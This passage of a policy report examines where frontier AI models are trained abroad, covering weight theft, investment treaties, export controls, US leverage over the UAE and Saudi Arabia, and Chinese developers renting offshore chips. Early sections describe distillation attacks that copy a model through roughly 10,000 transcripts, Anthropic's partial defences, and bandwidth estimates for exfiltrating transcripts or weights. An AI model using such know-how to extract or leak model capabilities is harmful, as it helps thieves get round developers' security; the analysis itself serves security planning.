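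Stolen weights lose commercial value quickly, though there is no market price to measure the decline. If the computing power behind frontier models keeps doubling every six months, then after a year a stolen model will have had a quarter as much computing power as the newest one, and after two years a sixteenth. The value of stolen weights also depends on the best free alternative. The blogger who summarised Anthropic's report considers GLM 5.3, which anyone can use, as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, a thief would gain almost nothing by stealing Mythos 5. If the best free model is a few months behind, the thief gains roughly a few months' lead. The best target is therefore an unreleased model at the end of its training run, when its lead is longest.

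Some of the danger from a stolen model lasts longer than the model's commercial value. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that stolen models could speed up cyberattacks or help someone cause a new pandemic. Software companies can repair the flaws that an old model finds, but a model that can help design a pathogen keeps that ability when a better one comes out. A government worried about weapons therefore has less reason than a developer worried about competitors to accept some risk of last year's model being stolen in Abu Dhabi.

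### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can imitate a model without access to its weights through distillation, in which it asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In 2024, RAND's experts were very unsure how far this and related methods could go. Researchers had already recovered one layer of several OpenAI models through the company's public API, but the experts' opinions on extracting a whole model this way ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

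By 2026 Anthropic treated distillation as a practical threat. It counts an attack as successful if someone collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to make another model clearly better at tasks such as coding, hacking or biology. To make transcripts less useful for training, it summarises the model's reasoning before showing it and has a smaller model paraphrase some of the text between steps. When Anthropic trained other models on the altered transcripts, these defences clearly reduced the improvement in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The company calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

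Ten thousand transcripts would take up only about 0.8 GB if each contained 20,000 tokens, far less than the weights. A cap of 25 kilobits per second would delay the theft of the full weights by 20 years, but the transcripts could leave the site in three days. An insider might also see the model's original reasoning, which customers never see. Thiergart and colleagues therefore count a model's outputs among the assets to protect. To save bandwidth, they suggest removing the reasoning before answers leave the protected area, which would also help protect the outputs.

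Distillation reduces some actors' need to steal weights more than others'. A company that already has a strong model, plenty of chips and good engineers can use a rival's answers to close part of the gap. Chinese developers fit that description and can query models from anywhere, which weakens the argument that training in the Gulf would give China something it could not otherwise get. A host state without a leading AI developer could do less with the transcripts and would gain more from a finished model, which it would only have to run. Anthropic expects stealing weights to become more attractive as customer checks tighten and defences against distillation improve, because these measures make every easier method more difficult.

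## Treaties, insurance and chip supply as restraints on a host

Where hardware cannot protect a model, a host government is more likely to keep its promises if it would lose more than it gained by breaking them. It might have to pay compensation, or it might lose something it wants from the developer's home state, such as the next shipment of chips.

### What an investment treaty protects

A bilateral investment treaty usually lets an investor from one country bring a claim against the other country's government before international arbitrators. Nearly all these treaties allow expropriation only for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process and with compensation. They also cover indirect expropriation, in which the state leaves the owner's title alone but destroys most of the property's value or use. There is no fixed threshold, so arbitrators consider how much the owner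 lost, for how long, and why the state acted. A ban on exporting chips might not qualify if the owner could still earn money from them in the host country. The owner would have a stronger case if the state ran the site for two years, because chips age quickly.

Many treaties also excuse measures that protect a state's essential security interests, and some let the state judge what is necessary. In 2011 India cancelled a lease of satellite capacity to the company Devas because it wanted the radio spectrum for its armed forces and other public uses. Devas's Mauritian shareholders brought a treaty claim. In 2016 the arbitrators decided that the security exception covered the 60 percent of the spectrum reserved for the military, and that India owed compensation only for the rest. A host that seized a computing cluster could likewise try to reduce the compensation it owed by assigning most of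 the chips to its defense ministry.

### No treaty with the United States

American developers in the Gulf don't have even this protection. *United Arab Emirates*, a page in the treaty database of UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, lists 126 bilateral investment treaties that the UAE has signed since 1966, including a few that have ended, but none with the United States. The two countries signed a trade and investment framework in 2004, but such agreements set up talks between officials and give investors no right to arbitration. Saudi Arabia has only a similar framework with the United States, from 2003, according to UNCTAD's *Saudi Arabia*.

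A developer could hold its investment through a subsidiary in Singapore, which has treaties in force with both countries, but it would have to do so before a dispute was foreseeable. Philip Morris used a Hong Kong company to challenge Australia's plain-packaging law for cigarettes and lost in 2015, because it had reorganised its ownership when the dispute was already foreseeable.

A developer can also negotiate a right to arbitration in a contract with the host government. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group, had registered 175 cases based on contracts by the end of 2025, 16 percent of its total, according to Pinsent Masons. When Saudi Arabia joined ICSID, it reserved the right to withhold disputes about oil and "acts of sovereignty". Taking over a data center in an emergency would surely be an act of sovereignty, so a contract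 there should state explicitly that the government consents to arbitrate such disputes.

The contract must also bind the host government. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) describes the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement that accompanied Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024. Despite its title, the agreement is a contract between the two companies. It provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. Microsoft could use it against G42, but probably not against the Emirati government if that government ordered the breach. Chavez found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE.

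### What an award is worth

Even an investor with a right to arbitration will wait a long time. *2021 Empirical Study* (Hodgson, Kryvoi and Hrcka, 2021) examined more than 400 investor-state cases. ICSID cases took about four years and eight months, and claims above $1 billion took almost eight years on average. Investors who won had claimed an average of $1.5 billion and received an average of $438 million. A few huge cases raise those averages, and the median award was $21 million.

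According to HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026), tribunals awarded investors no damages in 70 percent of the cases they decided in the 2026 fiscal year, compared with 55 percent over ICSID's history. The annual figure comes from a small number of cases, so the historical one is a better guide. If 45 percent of claimants win and they receive 29 percent of what they ask for, a claim is worth about 13 percent of the amount claimed, before legal costs. This estimate is rough because investors often inflate their claims and some disputes settle.

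An investor that wins an award still has to collect it. ICSID's member states must enforce its awards as if they were final judgments of their own courts, but they may still protect a foreign state's embassies, central bank reserves and other public property from creditors. Former shareholders of the oil company Yukos won more than $50 billion from Russia in 2014, in an arbitration outside ICSID. Russia had still not paid when it lost its last Dutch appeal in October 2025. The UAE would be an easier debtor to pursue because it has a lot of commercial property abroad. However, separate state companies and funds hold much of that property, and creditors would have to persuade a court to treat them as part of the state.

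Even prompt compensation would not make up for the loss of a training run. If the $37.9 billion cluster planned for Stargate UAE lasted four years, three months of its use would cost about $2.4 billion. A developer might recover about that much, but its main loss would be the months in which a rival released a better model. Arbitrators are reluctant to award profits that a business has not begun to earn, and an unfinished model has no record of profits. In 2000 a tribunal found that Mexico had expropriated a landfill from the American company Metalclad, but it based the compensation on what Metalclad had spent because the site had never operated.

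Arbitration works even less well for stolen weights. The developer would have to prove that the host made a copy, perhaps by revealing how its own security works, and compensation would not make the weights secret again.

### Insurance

Political-risk insurance pays an investor for losses caused by a government or political violence, and it pays much sooner than most arbitration. Policies commonly cover expropriation, war damage and restrictions on moving money out of the country. Some also cover a state's failure to honour an arbitration award. The insurer usually covers about nine-tenths of the loss and waits six months or a year before treating a seizure as permanent. After paying, it takes over the investor's claim against the host.

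Policies typically exclude losses caused by ordinary regulation that applies to everyone, by the investor breaking the law, or by war between major powers. The wording matters a great deal, as the owners of the aircraft stranded in Russia found. Most policies repay the money invested, up to an agreed limit, but not the profits the investor expected.

Insurance limits are small compared with the cost of a frontier site. The US International Development Finance Corporation, a government agency that insures American investments abroad, has advertised cover of up to $1 billion per project. Its main purpose is to help poorer countries, so a campus in Abu Dhabi may not qualify. Private insurers together can probably cover a few billion dollars for one project. Cover of $4 billion would be about a tenth of the planned cost of Stargate UAE. If G42 owns the chips, OpenAI would need to insure something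 else, such as its prepayments and its contractual right to use the chips.

Weights are hard to insure against secret copying. A policy against expropriation pays when the owner loses control of its property, but a developer whose model has been copied still has the model. The insurer would also need to know when the copying happened, who did it and how much money the developer lost, and the developer may not know any of these. Cyber insurance typically pays for investigators, lawyers and interrupted business, but not for the lost value of a trade secret.

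### What the UAE would lose

Losing American technology would hurt the UAE far more than paying for compensation or insurance. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping chips to South-East Asia during a US crackdown on Chinese access to AI technology there, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). The halt showed that supplies to a whole region can stop, although the dispute was over who was using the chips, not over a seizure. If the UAE seized a site, it would also risk losing software updates and military support while Iran was striking data centers nearby.

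The US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership of May 2025 sets out much of what each side would lose. Its full terms are not public. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) describes joint commitments to protect technology and a working group to monitor them. *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that the White House said the UAE had promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE".

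The deal's best-known figure is unofficial and comes from unnamed sources, who told Reuters that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department mentioned a quota. Chavez reports that 100,000 were expected to go to G42 and 400,000 to American companies operating in the country. In November 2025 Washington approved the sale of chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and the Washington Institute puts the Emirati share at 35,000. The Emirati ambassador did not confirm the first delivery until May 2026, a year after the partnership began.

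American companies would also run much of the equipment. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the campus's computing capacity was reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. A host that seized the site would probably lose these companies' staff and customers along with its supply of chips.

The commitments about China are less clear. The White House announced "strong protections" against diverting American technology, but the more specific promises came from G42. Chavez reports that G42 agreed with Microsoft to screen out Chinese customers, and that it separately removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. Those stakes reportedly went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees, so the Emirati leadership may have kept its interests in China even though G42 cut its own ties.

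American officials want evidence that the chips are going to the right users. In Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department ties continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance". The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a G42 pilot that uses cryptography to track every workload and lets American partners monitor the tracking in real time. This could expose a Chinese company renting chips under a false name, but it would not necessarily reveal an Emirati laboratory taking a machine apart. Depending on who can read the records, G42 might even learn a good deal about what its American tenants are doing.

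### The July 2026 upgrade

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, an export-control category mostly of close American allies. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), still requires a licence to export AI chips there unless the final recipient and all the users are on an approved list.

The list includes Emirati government agencies, among them the defense ministry and the armed forces, but state-owned companies do not qualify automatically. It also includes eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list, but any company can apply, and the Commerce Department must decide within 30 days. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are also listed, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department gives notice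 otherwise. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again.

That expiry date gives Washington considerable leverage over Stargate UAE. All the known parties are now approved, so chips can go there without a licence. But about 87 percent of the cluster's planned computing capacity comes after the first 200 megawatts, and many of the chips for it will presumably ship after April 2027. If G42 loses its approval, its purchases will need licences again. If G42 instead becomes an American company, the United States will gain a legal claim over the probable owner of the chips, although Sheikh Tahnoun might still control the company. The rule does not specify what becoming an American company involves.

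The upgrade lets the Emirati armed forces buy advanced chips openly, so they have less reason to seize anyone else's. But it also weakens a restraint on the host, because Washington no longer routinely approves those sales one licence at a time, and taking back a privilege from an ally is a bigger diplomatic step than delaying a licence. The July rule took effect without public comment or a waiting period because the export-control statute exempts such rules from both, and Washington could use the same exemption to reverse it quickly.

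### Saudi Arabia's terms

Saudi Arabia has a looser arrangement. Its state-owned AI company, Humain, plans to run its own "AI factories" on Nvidia chips, starting with 18,000 at a 500-megawatt site. Amazon is to operate the cloud service at a separate AI Zone, and the two companies said they would invest more than $5 billion in it. In October 2025 Chavez found no published security agreement for either project. The following month the US and Saudi governments signed an AI partnership with safeguards for American technology. According to the House Republican Policy Committee, the Commerce Department also approved up to 70,000 advanced chips for one company in each Gulf country.

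| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Investment treaty with the US | None | None |
| Government AI agreement | May 2025 | November 2025 |
| Chip sales approved in November 2025 | About 35,000 | About 35,000 |
| Effect of the July 2026 rule | Licence-free for approved users | None |
| Who runs the main sites | American companies in G42's buildings | Humain at its own sites, Amazon at the AI Zone |

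The Saudi government already owns Humain, so it has no need to seize the company's chips. At Humain's sites, the threat to cut off chip supply matters mainly for preventing misuse or resale to China. Saudi Arabia also has more to lose from a bad reputation at this stage, because it needs approval for most of the chips it hopes to buy. Humain has spoken of buying hundreds of thousands of chips over five years.

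### When the threat fails

Retaliation deters a host if the expected cost of taking something is greater than the gain:

expected cost = chance of proof × chance of retaliation × value of what the host would lose

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is worth $5 billion to a host and that US retaliation would cost the host $30 billion in future chips and other support. Suppose also that the United States retaliates in 80 percent of proven cases. The host cannot hide an open seizure, so the expected cost is $24 billion and the host leaves the site alone. If it secretly copies the weights, with a 10 percent chance that anyone proves it, the expected cost is only $2.4 billion, which is less than the model is worth. The chance of proof would have to exceed about 21 percent to deter copying.

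So cameras, tamper checks and frequent inspections help deter the host even when they can't stop it. But it is hard to prove that the host was responsible. A developer may suspect the host when the thief was an employee working for China, and Washington is unlikely to break with an ally over a suspicion.

A rival chip supplier would weaken the threat in every case. If Chinese chips were good enough to cut the host's loss from $30 billion to $6 billion, the expected cost of an open seizure would fall to $4.8 billion, slightly less than the model is worth. Chinese companies could do this without matching Nvidia's best chips, as long as they supplied enough chips for the host to manage without the United States. The Emirati ambassador says of American technology, "We are not hedging." That is sensible while American chips are better, but a future government could choose differently.

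The threat also weakens as models become more valuable. With the original numbers, a model worth more than $24 billion to the host would justify even an open seizure. That value is more plausible for a model that can do much of an AI laboratory's research, especially if the host already has a large cluster to run it on. The host might then expect to develop replacements for some of what it had lost. A developer should therefore worry most about the run that produces its most capable model, because the prospect of future chips restrains the host less then than during any earlier run.

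The threat of stopping chip exports is also a weak restraint on small encroachments. A host could raise the price of power, demand another inspection or insist that its own staff handle repairs, and none of these would justify cutting off an ally. Chavez describes a related danger, that an operator could add a few thousand chips and one building at a time until the site is far larger than anything American officials reviewed. Their main response would be to revoke licences, which Chavez considers costly and usually too late.

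### The host's leverage over Washington

The 80 percent chance of retaliation may be too high, because the United States also depends on the UAE, and a president would have to weigh that before punishing the UAE over a stolen model. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) links the July upgrade to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran. The rule cites Emirati help during Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes that began in February. American trade with the UAE reached $39 billion in 2025, with a $23 billion surplus for the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)*.

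Emirati money also gives the host influence over developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, has invested in OpenAI and backs its Stargate data centers in the United States. Chavez warns that Gulf financing could "invert leverage" and lead American companies to soften their positions on human rights or safety rules to keep their funding. In an article quoted by The National (2025), Christopher Chivvis and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called moving data centers to the Gulf "a major unforced error" that would be hard to reverse.

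The same investments also give Washington leverage over the UAE. The July rule values Emirati investment in the United States, presumably counting holdings of every kind, at more than $1 trillion, over 25 times the planned cost of Stargate UAE. The United States could freeze some of those assets, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. For a wealthy state with few people and many foreign assets, the threat of a freeze may be a stronger deterrent than the loss of chips. It would also last longer, because a rival chip supplier could not replace the frozen money.

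But the American government decides whether to use these threats, and its interests differ from the developer's. In Apple's dispute with Britain, Washington apparently stopped objecting once the order no longer covered Americans. It might likewise accept an Emirati copy of OpenAI's model if the alternative were losing an ally against Iran, particularly if it believed China would not obtain the copy. OpenAI would then have a new competitor, and the American government would have little reason to intervene.

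## The home government's power to stop a move

The American government can use its control over chips and money against an American developer as well as against a host government. How much it could stop depends on what the developer wants to move. A developer could move the whole company abroad to escape American law. It could stay American and add a data center in another country, as OpenAI has planned to do with Stargate UAE. Or it could move only a single training run, to chips that are already abroad.

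### Could a whole company leave?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that a developer probably could not escape the US government's control by moving abroad. A developer might want to leave because of strict regulation or because officials had used their powers to punish it. To become independent, it would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property. Renting from an American cloud company abroad would not be enough, because the US government could still give that company orders.

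Export controls cover the chips, and the president can change the Export Administration Regulations without asking Congress. Taking a controlled item out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells it, so a developer could need a licence to move its own machines abroad.

Redwood's argument that the government could block transfers of money and intellectual property rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. After the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the act allows the government to freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Redwood thinks the loss of American control over frontier AI would probably qualify as such a threat, in which case the president could stop the company from transferring funds, equipment or model weights. Violating either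 set of rules can lead to imprisonment.

A desperate company might abandon its American property and start again elsewhere. Redwood expects such a company to fall behind, because the US government could press chipmakers not to supply it by threatening their own access to American equipment and software. Nearly every large international bank does business in the United States and is also exposed to this kind of pressure, so the company might struggle even to pay salaries. It also could not move its chips unnoticed, because a frontier developer would need to move millions, and smugglers often move only a few thousand at a time.

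### How well the argument holds up

The step about chips is the best supported. Redwood found no good estimate of where each developer's computing capacity is, but says Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centers in the United States.

IEEPA is a less certain legal basis. It requires a threat from abroad, but the company is American and its dispute is with its own government. Presidents have read this condition broadly and courts have seldom objected, so it may not matter much. The act's exemption for "information or informational materials", which Redwood does not discuss, is a bigger problem. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions that the first Trump administration had placed on TikTok under IEEPA, partly because of that exemption. No court has decided whether model weights qualify. A file of numbers that runs on a machine is not much like a film or a newspaper,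 but the developer's lawyers would surely argue that weights are covered, and a judge might suspend the order while considering the argument. An export control on weights would be more reliable. The Commerce Department had one ready in 2025 but dropped it, and could write another without Congress.

Redwood's conclusion about whole companies still holds even if some of the government's steps fail. Freezing the company's money would be enough to stop a move, and the exemption for information does not protect bank accounts.

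Redwood also argues persuasively that the home government would have the political will to stop a move. It compares a frontier developer leaving to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. It acknowledges that the current administration has been lenient about chip exports, but points out that those exports earn profits for American companies, whereas a departing developer would take its profits with it.

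That distinction weakens Redwood's argument when a developer adds a site abroad rather than relocating. Nvidia sells the chips, American cloud companies run the machines, and the developer still pays American taxes. Redwood expects "substantial backlash" even if a company moves its data centers out gradually. Yet the White House celebrated the Abu Dhabi campus in 2025, and the Commerce Department made the campus easier to supply in July 2026. Washington could stop a new site by withholding chips, but until recently it showed little interest in doing so.

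### One training run

Most of the argument fails for a single training run. If Stargate UAE were operating and OpenAI decided to train its next model there, the chips would already have arrived lawfully, so the run would need no new chip licence. Engineers in California could send the code and data over a network, and the training would produce the weights in Abu Dhabi.

On paper, IEEPA fits this case better than it fits a company's departure. If G42 owns the chips, OpenAI's payments for them are transactions with a foreign company, and the president could block them. But the president would have to declare an emergency involving a country that Washington had just promoted to a group of close allies.

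| American power | Whole company leaves | New site abroad | One run at an existing site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Keep most of its chips in the US | Can stop deliveries | Little immediate effect |
| IEEPA | Can freeze its money, less clearly its weights | Can block investment and payments | Can block payments to a foreign chip owner |
| Pressure on suppliers and banks | Probably ruinous | A threat against future business | A threat against future business |
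| Chance that officials notice | Almost certain | Almost certain | Depends on reporting |

The last row may matter most, because a training run can start with just a schedule change, while hundreds of employees and several banks would know about a departure. The Biden administration had a way to find out about such runs because it used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require reports from developers (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

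If officials did learn of a training run and objected, they might not need a specific law to stop it. The developer would be easier to pressure than one that had left the country, because its executives, bank accounts and most of its computing would still be in the United States, and it would want the government's goodwill for its next data center.

### Half at home

The United States came close to directly limiting foreign capacity. The short-lived Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025 would have controlled exports of model weights and sorted countries into three tiers, with eighteen close partners in the first and the UAE and Saudi Arabia in the second. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from that winter, says that large American cloud companies would have had to keep at least 50 percent of their installed computing capacity in the United States. They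 would have faced tighter limits in the second tier, where a company using the rule's general authorisation could have put no more than 7 percent of its AI computing in any one country.

The 7 percent limit would have affected the Gulf far more than the 50 percent one. Stargate UAE's planned capacity equals about 2.02 million H100s. If a single American cloud company owned all of it, that company would have needed this much capacity worldwide:

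2.02 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ 29 million H100-equivalents

If G42 owned the chips instead, they would have fallen under separate limits for foreign buyers.

Neither percentage restricted how the chips were used. A company with 60 percent of its capacity at home could have trained its best model abroad if the foreign cluster was large enough. The rule therefore protected the weights only indirectly, by protecting America's share of the hardware.

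The Commerce Department dropped the framework, including both limits, in May 2025, but the idea behind the 50 percent limit reappeared that month in the agreement with the UAE. Keeping half of capacity at home requires matching any capacity abroad with an equal amount in the United States, and the UAE's promise to match its own data centers with American ones would have roughly the same effect. But that promise binds the UAE, and it does not stop an individual developer from moving most of its work to Abu Dhabi.

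### The threatened tax

On 20 November 2026 Trump told a news conference that American companies building data centers in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he first said the government would not allow such projects, then that companies "can" build them but would have to pay. He also said the administration would not let a proposed data center in Finland go ahead.

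The reason given was that "China will take all of them", which could mean that China would win the investment or that it would get hold of the sites. Mollman describes the proposal as part of an effort to stay ahead of China and keep data centers and their jobs at home, which suggests the first meaning. Finland, as a NATO member, would also be an odd example of a country likely to let China into its data centers.

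Trump gave no rate, date or list of companies for the penalty and had not yet told administration officials about it, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News published as *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). Three days later, *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* (Hale, 2026) still described a ban as something Trump was looking to impose. No order or bill appears to have followed by early December.

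Only Congress can levy federal taxes (Bragg, 2026, *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*). Democrats won control of Congress in November, so from January a tax would need their votes. The president cannot simply use IEEPA instead, because the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the act does not authorise tariffs. Redwood notes that the ruling concerned taxes rather than outright restrictions. Trump may therefore have a stronger legal basis for forbidding a foreign data center than for taxing it.

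The reach of a tax would also depend on its wording. A 10 percent tax on the projected cost of Stargate UAE would come to about $3.8 billion, but G42 is building the cluster and probably owns the chips, so a tax on American companies that build abroad might not apply to an American company that rents.

The threat came when developers were also facing opposition at home. Bragg cites a count of 53 local and state ballot measures on data centers through November 2026, in which voters favoured limiting development 52 times. A developer turned away by an American county could be taxed for building in Finland instead. A company signing a ten-year lease abroad now has to consider that Congress might pass the tax.

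### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer that keeps everything in the United States is exposed to the American government's own disputes with it. In early 2026, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes the confrontation that followed in February. In the same week, officials treated the models as both essential to national defense and a danger to it. They threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on their terms, or else to label the company a supply-chain risk and exclude it from military work.

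The Pentagon chose to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and did so under two different laws. In August a federal court in California found one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* says the company sought a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

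The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every developer has that ability, so the same reasoning could apply to any company that is in a dispute with the Pentagon. The argument could be stronger against a developer that trains abroad, because government lawyers could add that a foreign state might also have influenced the model.

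### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the closest American counterpart to host states' requisition laws, though it is weaker than some of them. Redwood notes that the sections that let a president expropriate property have expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts that remain. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides for loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers.

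Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the government could probably demand computing time ahead of a developer's paying customers. It is much less clear whether the government could make a developer retrain a model or remove the model's restrictions. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reports that Trump says the act and other existing laws can deal with AI threats, but that experts warn nobody has tested these tools on frontier models.

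Most of the act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Section 2004 of the stopgap bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the deadline from 30 September, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law in early September. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the act to September 2031 and limit Title I orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit would be less restrictive than it sounds, because presidents often declare national emergencies.

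A lapse in the Defense Production Act would give developers little lasting protection. Congress has reauthorised the act at least 53 times and renewed it after both lapses in the past 40 years, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The more recent lapse, in late 2025, had ended by the end of November. Contracts already made under the act stay in force during a lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The section that protects companies from damages claims when they obey an order is among the few that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

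### Does a foreign site protect a developer from its own government?

A data center in Abu Dhabi would not have helped Anthropic, because the designation drove away customers regardless of where the company's chips were. A priority order under Title I would likewise go to the American parent company, whose executives would have to obey it or face penalties, wherever the machines were.

If one government closes a data center, a developer with a site in another country may still have computing capacity there. This protection is limited because Washington can block the payments and future chips that a foreign site needs, and the host government might side with Washington.

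Storing model weights in a second country makes them harder to keep secret, because one successful copy is enough to lose the model. A developer with weights in Texas and Abu Dhabi has to guard against both governments. The American government can also order the company to retrieve material from Abu Dhabi, whereas the UAE has much less power over what is in Texas. Using both countries therefore makes sense for a developer that mainly fears a shutdown, but one that mainly fears theft or coercion gains almost nothing unless it can move the whole company beyond American reach.

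### Leaving China

The Chinese government relies more on controlling people and technology than on controlling chips, because the best chips come from abroad. Its commerce ministry keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export without permission. In August 2020, while the US government was trying to force the sale of TikTok, the ministry added personalised recommendation algorithms to that list. TikTok's Chinese owner then needed the Chinese government's approval to sell the app's algorithm, its most valuable part. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

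China exercised this control over Manus even after the company had moved its headquarters to Singapore. The startup, which makes an AI agent that carries out tasks for its users, began in China and moved in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China during the review. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission, which reviews foreign investment for security risks, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

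Manus built its product largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's, so Beijing was prepared to intervene even when there were no frontier weights to protect. A company that had trained a leading model in China could expect at least as much resistance.

The American and Chinese methods have different gaps. Redwood concedes that the measures it describes probably would not stop individual Americans from leaving with their own money. American engineers can also generally work abroad unless prosecutors bring a case. China can stop its engineers from leaving, but this is less useful once a company's code and most of its staff are in Singapore.

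Beijing has less reason to object when a Chinese developer rents chips abroad but keeps its headquarters and founders in China. The developer is more likely to face obstacles from Washington, which controls the export of the chips. In November 2026, Washington tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote use of them (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*).

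## What developers have done so far

Most of the public evidence about AI training abroad comes from Chinese developers, who went to South-East Asia because American export controls kept the best chips out of China. Their choices show how companies weighed the limits imposed by those controls against exposure to a foreign government.

### Renting chips that China could not import

Until November 2026, American rules restricted who could receive advanced chips much more tightly than who could use them over a network. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send such chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the company is in Singapore, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In January 2026, the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the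 Commerce Department's export-control agency, relaxed the treatment of some chips sold to China. Sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China stayed off limits, but a Chinese developer could still rent them in a data center that someone else owned.

By late 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asia, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. Such training had grown steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. The companies typically leased data centers from non-Chinese owners. A data center operator in Singapore called the region "an obvious choice" because developers could get the best chips there legally.

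DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China. It had built up a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the export bans took effect. Huawei, which wants developers to train on its own chips, had engineers stationed at DeepSeek's headquarters. DeepSeek is only one company, but its choice fits the view that the others went abroad for chips and would otherwise have trained at home.

Chinese rules kept some training in China even as American rules pushed general training abroad. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that the big technology companies may not move private data out of the country. Developers therefore had to do the training in China when a Chinese client wanted a model customised with its own data.

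### Eighty terabytes in four suitcases

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal report (Huang and Lin, 2025), describes one such training run. In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers' employer, unnamed in the report, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center.

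The engineers had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data had left China. They flew because sending the data online could have taken months. That estimate implies a slow connection, since 80 terabytes takes about 74 days to send at 100 megabits per second but about 18 hours at the 10 gigabits per second common in data centers.

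They brought home several hundred gigabytes, including the model's weights. At 100 megabits per second, sending 500 gigabytes takes only about 11 hours. So although the data was hard to move, the finished model, which is what a thief would want, was small enough to send over almost any connection.

The company tried to hide what it was doing from customs officers and chip suppliers. The engineers split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at the airport. When Nvidia and its vendors began checking users more strictly, the data center asked the company to stop renting through its Singaporean subsidiary. The company then registered a Malaysian subsidiary with three local citizens as directors. Huang and Lin describe no comparable precautions against the data center's staff or the Malaysian government.

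That makes sense if the company had little to lose. It rented the servers, so in a seizure it would have lost computing time and perhaps some prepaid rent, but no hardware. Theft would also matter less to a developer that planned to publish its weights, as Alibaba does with many of its Qwen models. An American developer that keeps its best model secret has much more to lose and may not accept the same risk for the same chips.

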